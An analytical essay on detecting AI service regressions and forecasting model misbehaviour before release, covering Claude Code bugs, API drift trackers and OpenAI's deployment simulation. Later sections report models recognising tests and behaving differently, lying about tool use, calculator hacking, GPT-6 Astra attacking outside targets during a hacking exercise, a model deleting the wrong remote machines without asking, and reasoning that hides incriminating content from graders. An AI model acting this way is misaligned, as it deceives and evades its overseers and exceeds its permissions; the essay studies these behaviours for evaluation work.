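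Anthropic expanded its public explanation as the investigation went on. In an early notice, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company blamed a single software rollout that had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. By 9 September it was reporting two bugs and had marked both as resolved (Willison, 2025). On 12 September its engineers were still removing the compiler fault from Opus 3, after users reported problems consistent with it.

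### Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a later wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the models directly, rather than through these products, were unaffected.

The earliest change was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts, and in February Anthropic set the default to high for the new Opus 4.6. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss worth accepting. In early April Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, still defended medium effort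 as the best balance for most users.

Many of those users disagreed. Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box, but one programmer in the same discussion did not know about it until output quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day of work. Most people kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the choice more visible, so the default largely determined which setting they used. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

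Meanwhile, on 26 March, it had released a change meant to help people who returned to an old session. On each turn, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. The servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, so that they don't have to process the same text again, but they delete it when a session goes quiet. They would then have to process a returning user's next request from scratch, so engineers decided to shorten that request by removing the old reasoning just once, if the session had been idle for more than an hour.

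By mistake, the program kept removing it at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. As the model worked, it had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and noticed odd choices of tools. GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when it had only its own notes, which suggests how much such a loss can hurt performance. The repeated deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

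The faulty code got past several human and automated reviews, tests of its parts and of the whole program, and Anthropic's own staff using the product. The fault only appeared in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and most tests probably don't leave a session idle that long. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

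Afterwards, Anthropic had its models review the faulty code again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew where it was.

The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

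A drop on one evaluation out of a broad set is fairly weak evidence, since one of them may drop by chance, but chance is less likely here because both models showed the drop. Anthropic also does not specify whether 3% means percentage points. Deleting a sentence has very little downside, though, so the company did not need much evidence to justify it.

### Why the faults looked like random variation

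| What changed | Who was affected | Start | Fix | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Some Sonnet 4 users, mostly on Anthropic's own service | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; complete on Anthropic's and Google's platforms by 16 September | An investigation prompted by growing user reports |
| Servers gave rare tokens high probabilities | Some users of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | The same investigation |
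| A compiler bug could drop the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5 users; possibly some users of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic saw it in Haiku 3.5; user reports pointed to Opus 3 |
| Default effort fell from high to medium | Claude Code users on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | User complaints |
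| Claude Code kept deleting earlier reasoning | Users of the same two models who returned to idle sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | User reports, then more than a week of investigation |
| The system prompt limited the length of answers | Claude Code users on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A broader evaluation during the investigation |

One day in late August 2025, a programmer using Opus 4.1 might have found Chinese characters in their code, while most Sonnet 4 users noticed nothing. A week later, Opus 4.1 was fine again and many more Sonnet 4 users had trouble. The extra complaints were spread across models, platforms and dates, and Anthropic reports that in both episodes it could not at first tell them from the normal variation in user feedback.

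Averages also do little to reveal these faults. Even if every misrouted request had failed outright in mid-August, the overall success rate for Sonnet 4 would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is hard to detect without a very large sample. Separate counts for each model and platform would have made some of the faults easier to see. For example, complaints about Opus 4.1 should have risen on 25 August and fallen after the 28th. But Anthropic had no clear way to connect the reports it saw online to its recent changes.

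User reports were therefore essential. Anthropic credits an evaluation with finding only one of the six changes, the prompt line, and it ran that evaluation because people had complained. In 2026 it wrote that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had "ultimately allowed" it to find and fix the problems.

Users were better at noticing faults than at explaining them. In the April discussion, one user who had published a long analysis of Claude Code logs accused Anthropic of secretly cutting the model's thinking when its servers were busy, and of hiding the thinking so that nobody would notice. Cherny replied that hiding it changed only the display, and that its absence from saved logs had probably distorted the analysis. Anthropic denies in both postmortems that it degrades its models on purpose. Yet the caching fault was almost certainly active while they argued.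 Cherny asked another user who complained for a bug report, so that the team could check whether the behaviour was "within variance". After the postmortem, Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints had real causes but the models were not to blame.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

Anthropic's accounts cover failures serious enough to need explaining. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how routine updates affect a coding tool. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source tool from Alibaba, with the same model on their own server, so that no provider could change the model unnoticed. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and a task counted as solved if the repaired program passed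 all its tests.

The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. The later versions also used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, so a customer who pays by the token would have paid about twice as much for similar results. Whenever the researchers traced a decline to particular code, that code had passed all of the project's automatic checks. Those checks test whether the code runs correctly, not how well a model works with it.

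They also looked at which parts of the scaffold had changed before quality fell. The riskiest parts to change were the one that communicates with the model and the one that manages its context, where Anthropic's caching fault lay. With 35 releases, this is only a correlation. The study is also limited to one tool, one model and 50 tasks, and it stopped each attempt after ten minutes, which may have put later releases that worked in more steps at a disadvantage. Its main result still undermines the assumption that an update to the scaffold is an improvement. Updates are also frequent, with four of the five coding tools that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed publishing at least ten releases a week.

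### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Even before these episodes, people suspected that companies quietly made their models worse. In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to offer scientific support for this suspicion. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on tasks such as deciding whether a number is prime, writing code and answering sensitive questions. The June version did much worse on the prime numbers and the code.

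In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study confused capability with behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months, and companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training that companies repeat regularly, mostly changes which of those capabilities the model displays for a given prompt. In the code test, for example, the June version had started to add text around its programs. The study's researchers had checked only whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct, so they counted outputs with the extra text as failures.

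The test on primes had a worse problem because all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later revised the study and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite. Half of them were, so a model can score about 50% this way without doing any arithmetic. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

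The March version's 84% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor because the two teams used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so the model could not take the shortcut of finding a small factor. Chen and colleagues chose numbers at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five composites in that range can be divided by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could identify 16,450 as composite by writing that it is even. So it probably could test for small factors and guessed when there were none.

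The revised study shows that people who kept using the same prompt got worse results, but the critics were right that it doesn't show GPT-4 had lost an ability. They also accepted that this distinction is little comfort to users, because a product built on GPT-4 can break when the model's behaviour shifts, even if a new prompt would restore the old behaviour. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

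The study is also weak evidence of silent change, because OpenAI offered the March and June versions to developers as separate, dated models. M itself had changed, as it did in the company's sycophantic update of 2025. Ordinary users saw only the name "GPT-4". Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, doubted that the model was declining. He thought OpenAI's failure to publish release notes might be more important.

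### Watching hosted models from outside

When a service has no release notes, outsiders can look for changes by repeatedly sending it the same questions. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT every month. ChatGPT's score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and the researchers could only guess that an update was responsible. Repeating whole benchmarks is also expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

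Later methods mostly test whether the output has changed at all, which is easier to establish than whether it has become worse. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of judging how likely it is that two collections of answers came from the same source. *You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of generated text in a similar way, and proposes that developers share the work through community-run "observatories".

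Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the question to a single letter. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top candidates. Some services provide these numbers on request. They vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over many requests and computes

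S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in two periods and n is the number of tokens observed. A large S suggests that something has changed. In tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, this detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against $146 for *Model Equality Testing*.

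They tracked 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers. They had asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes; two did not answer and two said they could not share details. Without the providers' records, nobody can tell how many of the 37 changes were real, or whether they made the answers better or worse. In one case, only the way of writing out the tokens seemed to have changed. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied them.

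Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, then set the temperature as low as possible. Suppose an update raises one of the two tied scores by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the split between the tokens moves from 50:50 to about 51:49, which is very hard to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to 99:1, which is noticeable after a few requests. The researchers followed 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in a provider's public changelog about redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

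The same kind of test can expose resellers who do not deliver the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used *Model Equality Testing*, among other methods, and found that the answers one reseller sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official models' answers on two benchmarks. Passing the test does not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

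None of these methods would have helped much in detecting Anthropic's faults. A tracker that sends one request an hour would have hit the original routing error about once every five days, and the odd reply might well have looked like noise. The Claude Code changes did not affect direct calls to the model.

A tracker has to run the whole product to catch faults in its scaffold. MarginLab does this by running the latest release of Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project. In a Hacker News discussion of the tracker in January 2026, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that a scaffold fault had entered the product on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back two days later. One of the creators of SWE-bench objected there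 that 50 tasks a day were too few, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 tasks, chance alone can move a day's score by as much as 14 percentage points in either direction.

In another Hacker News thread, the tracker's maker agreed that the daily figures were not very useful and that weekly ones were more sensitive. Even the small daily test would cost $100 to $150 at the normal price for direct access to the model, so the project used a $200 monthly subscription. A larger sample would still have missed the caching fault of March 2026 if, as seems likely, no test session was idle for an hour.

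## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

A company can check how well its tests predict a new model's behaviour by forecasting how often the model will misbehave, then releasing it and counting how often it does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series. They predicted most of the large changes, but overall their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

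### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It uses conversations that people had with the current model, Y, to forecast how a candidate model, X, will behave. There are five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and keeps each conversation up to that message. If someone asked about ibuprofen and then mentioned kidney trouble, the opening might end with the remark about the kidneys, and Y's reply to it is gone.
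2. X writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds anything new to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and counts. If 20 in 100,000 of X's replies fail, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader reads X's real conversations under the same instructions, and the team compares the two counts.

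The failure rate on difficult prompts can't be used directly to predict the failure rate after release, because testers chose the prompts for their difficulty. Random openings have roughly the mix of topics that X will meet, including some that no tester would think of. The scaffold and context are also much closer to those of the live service than in a test of the model alone. But the simulation stops after one reply, so it misses how users respond to X. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

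The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out enterprise customers, its own employees, temporary chats, coding sessions, developers' direct calls to the models and any conversation with an attached file. The results may therefore be of little use to, for example, a law firm that uploads contracts.

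The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are forms of disallowed content, such as hate, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts covered nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. For each kind, the team fitted a line, log q = α log x + β, to predict the failure rate q in use from the failure rate x on the prompts. Each line uses data from only three earlier models, so its predictions are unlikely to be precise. The second forecast assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

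### When did OpenAI make the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", which normally means filed before the events they predict. According to the paper's appendix, the team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which it says was before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

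(The dates don't quite fit together. The team counted misbehaviour from 12 to 26 March, and says that this period began seven days after release. That would put the release on 5 March, a day before the first filing. It matters little, since nobody had seen any outcomes by then.)

The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made without knowing the outcome, but too late to help anyone decide whether to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are even weaker evidence because the team made them in retrospect.

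### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A company about to release a model will first want to know which problems will get worse. The hard prompts covered nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rates of these changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for about 84% of changes this large.

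Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concern extremist content. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change each time, while the rate in use went up, down and up again. This is a real defect in the test, but it is counted three times. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7, a much narrower margin.

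Violent wrongdoing, meaning help with violent crime, is a better example of how hard prompts can mislead. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly predicted a fall.

The simulation also estimates rates, which are harder to get right than the direction of a change. The table gives some of these rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

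| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation forecast. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

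Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Any sensible guess will correlate well, though, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates stay the same as for the previous model.

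The formal comparison between those two was also close. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast f against the observed share q with

−[q log f + (1 − q) log(1 − f)],

where lower is better, and averaged the scores over the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation came out slightly worse than the previous model's rates. The p-value for the hypothesis that it was better was 0.66, when researchers usually want less than 0.05.

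This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 hurt the simulation's result more than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The simulation would have won if fabricated facts were excluded, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the grader for that category is less precise. But the simulation would have lost badly without its success on lying about tools. A draw seems the fairest verdict, since two or three categories can decide the result.

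The simulation predicted the new model's rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Singling out the categories that changed most favours the simulation, because using the old rates amounts to forecasting no change. Nobody knows before release which categories will change most. The old rates can be as accurate as the simulation on average, but they cannot warn a company about a new problem.

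The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the hard prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content, with a p-value of 0.047. The p-value in the April analysis had been 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in how it had computed the hard-prompt forecasts, and correcting the mistake made those forecasts more accurate. Williams and colleagues therefore warn readers not to treat the final result as confirmatory. For the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones OpenAI could have used when deciding on the release, the p-value was 0.13.

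### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. After release, the team could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations. Let r(A→B) be the rate at which model A misbehaves when it continues conversations that people had with model B, and r(A) the rate at which A misbehaves in real use. Then

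r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The last factor compares matching conversations, so any gap beyond chance comes from the simulated environment. The factor before it keeps the environment the same and varies only the conversations. The two errors can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

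The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking miss. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different software from the software that runs ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If so, the result is encouraging, because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

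Later figures suggest the repair helped but was incomplete. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error for disallowed content was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For dishonest and other misaligned behaviour, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain well.

The conversations also change over time. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was editing system prompts and making other changes during those weeks, so users may not have caused all the variation. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, about five weeks before GPT-5.4 came out. Williams and colleagues now think that more recent conversations might have worked better.

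A forecast also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour on the list, and the audit in the third step is supposed to find the others. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later audit of a simulation of that release found it. This is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that this audit should have caught any new behaviour that occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000 replies, but this holds only if the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times in the sample, and there is little evidence for that so far.

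OpenAI has used the method for later models, with less checking. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described it as "still experimental", and by the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed its software too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI picked out four statistically significant changes, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If it made about 20 comparisons, as in the earlier study, chance alone would produce about two significant changes.

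### Can models tell a test from real use?

Even a well-chosen test may mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently because of that. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways, using conversations and test runs by GPT-5.2:

- For detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use.
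- For stated awareness, a monitor searched the model's private reasoning for remarks that it was in an evaluation of its alignment.
- For metagaming, a monitor looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model's answer.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector says "test" | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
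| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests were tests in a sense, because people were trying out ChatGPT's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

The detector labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their real values. This is expected, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations with its own users and everything except the last reply was real. The result still shows that the simulation adds few clues that a conversation is a test, at least in ordinary chat.

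### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The detector's results show that a model can recognise most traditional tests when asked. They don't show that it does so unprompted, and the lower figures for stated awareness suggest that it often doesn't, or doesn't write it down. They also don't show that recognising a test would change its behaviour. A model that behaved well only in conversations the detector labels as tests would pass practically every traditional test but behave well in only about one in twenty real conversations. Nobody has found such a model, but the traditional tests could not rule it out.

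There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested has some effect on its behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the company's earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. During one part of o3's training, the share of alignment tests with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

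More awareness did not reliably mean better behaviour, though. In many of the tests, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight but misbehaved as often as before, or more often. A model may correctly guess that it is in a test but misjudge what the testers want. For instance, it may conclude that they will reward it for following every instruction, including a dangerous one.

Outside organisations that tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026 could not tell how much its awareness of being tested had affected their results. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 41% of Astra's runs at one high setting of reasoning effort and in 51% at the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's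 alignment in either direction.

The UK's AI Security Institute had the opposite difficulty, because Astra did misbehave. The institute gave it hard hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the exercise overstates how dangerous it is. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before going beyond their task.

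One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Igor Ivanov, an independent researcher, reports building tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes) that models cannot distinguish from production data. He doesn't mind if models then always suspect a test, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. That seems right for measurement, since equally strong suspicion in both settings should affect the results in the same way.

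### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A chat reply is fairly easy to regenerate, but a coding agent's task is harder to repeat because the agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times. Testers often cannot rebuild every outside system as it was during the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

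Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding tool. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. For example, if the new model ran the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, even if that result was a connection error.

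To measure realism, the team showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. But the team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a different judge might tell the endings apart more often. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

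One forecast for agents seems to have come true. Before the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation suggested that it would take seriously unwanted actions in employees' coding sessions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the real sessions, it saw increases similar in size to those forecast. In one real session, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote machines. The model could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. The forecast was easier than one based only on the old model's sessions, because some of the openings in the simulation came from sessions with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

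OpenAI simulated 54,218 Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra may have behaved better because it noticed the simulation, since its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could only remove cases in which a model had written down its suspicion.

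OpenAI regards the judge's 42.6% as better evidence of realism than the awareness figures, because several models had produced the original sessions. Both results contrast with the near-perfect match for ordinary chat, and they suggest that agents are still much harder to simulate than chat.

### Can outsiders make their own forecasts?

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the ChatGPT study, because the conversations are private. Outside reactions seem to have been comments more than replications. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the move from challenging prompts to production traffic, arguing that it matters little whether someone can trick a model into making hateful statements if it rarely makes them in practice.

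The best public substitute so far for recent ChatGPT conversations is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed that researchers could publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Tests on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

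*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes forecasts made from such data as "surprisingly accurate". When GPT-5.1 was tested on messages from WildChat, a public chat dataset, it showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the behaviour was unknown when people wrote those messages. But the 95% range for the forecasts' error is a factor of 11 in either direction. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

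Predictions based on WildChat are much less accurate for misbehaviour involving agents and tools. Errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents and tools were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depends on the type of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest loss for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model privately thought.

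WildChat, a public collection of conversations, allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its conversation openings to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for drawing out dangerous behaviour in artificial conversations. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because everyday conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults.

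A judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### Rare disasters, new uses and hidden reasoning

Deployment simulation will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its current method to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the resulting rates, but researchers would need to know which conversations are risky. OpenAI still recommends red teaming and other targeted tests for very rare failures.

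Old conversations also contain few examples of how people will use a new ability. If a pharmacy's assistant could only answer questions last month and can order medicines this month, hardly any of last month's customers will have asked it to place an order. The successive GPT-5 models were fairly similar products, so the good results for them don't show that the method would work after a change like this.

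The most awkward limit is that the study's grader relies on the model's private reasoning to identify several kinds of misbehaviour. It counts a false statement as a "fabricated fact", for instance, only if that reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was false. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. If a future model lies without any sign of it in its reasoning, the grader will miss the lies both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast would then closely match the measured outcome even though both omitted those lies.

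## How is the quality of a live service measured?

The "observed" rates that OpenAI compared with its GPT-5.4 forecasts were also estimates, because a model graded the conversations and presumably made mistakes. Most companies that want to know how often a chat service fails have to estimate it in a similar way. They record requests and answers, have a grader label a sample, and calculate a rate from the labels. When failures are rare, a small grading error can be larger than the failure rate.

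### From the log to a sample

A company can use a log of questions and answers to judge whether its service works, but the log is little help in finding out why the service stopped working. To find the cause, the company also needs to record the version of the model, the system prompt and the program, and the server that produced each answer. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that such logging is difficult when a service runs on many separate machines. Logs also contain private information, so companies often leave some customers out of their studies. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports on consumers' conversations with Claude but not on those of business customers. A company cannot use such a sample to measure how well the service works for the customers it left out.

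The company also has to decide whether to count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the same traffic, but the share of users is higher because someone who sends a hundred messages is counted even if only one of them shows these signs.

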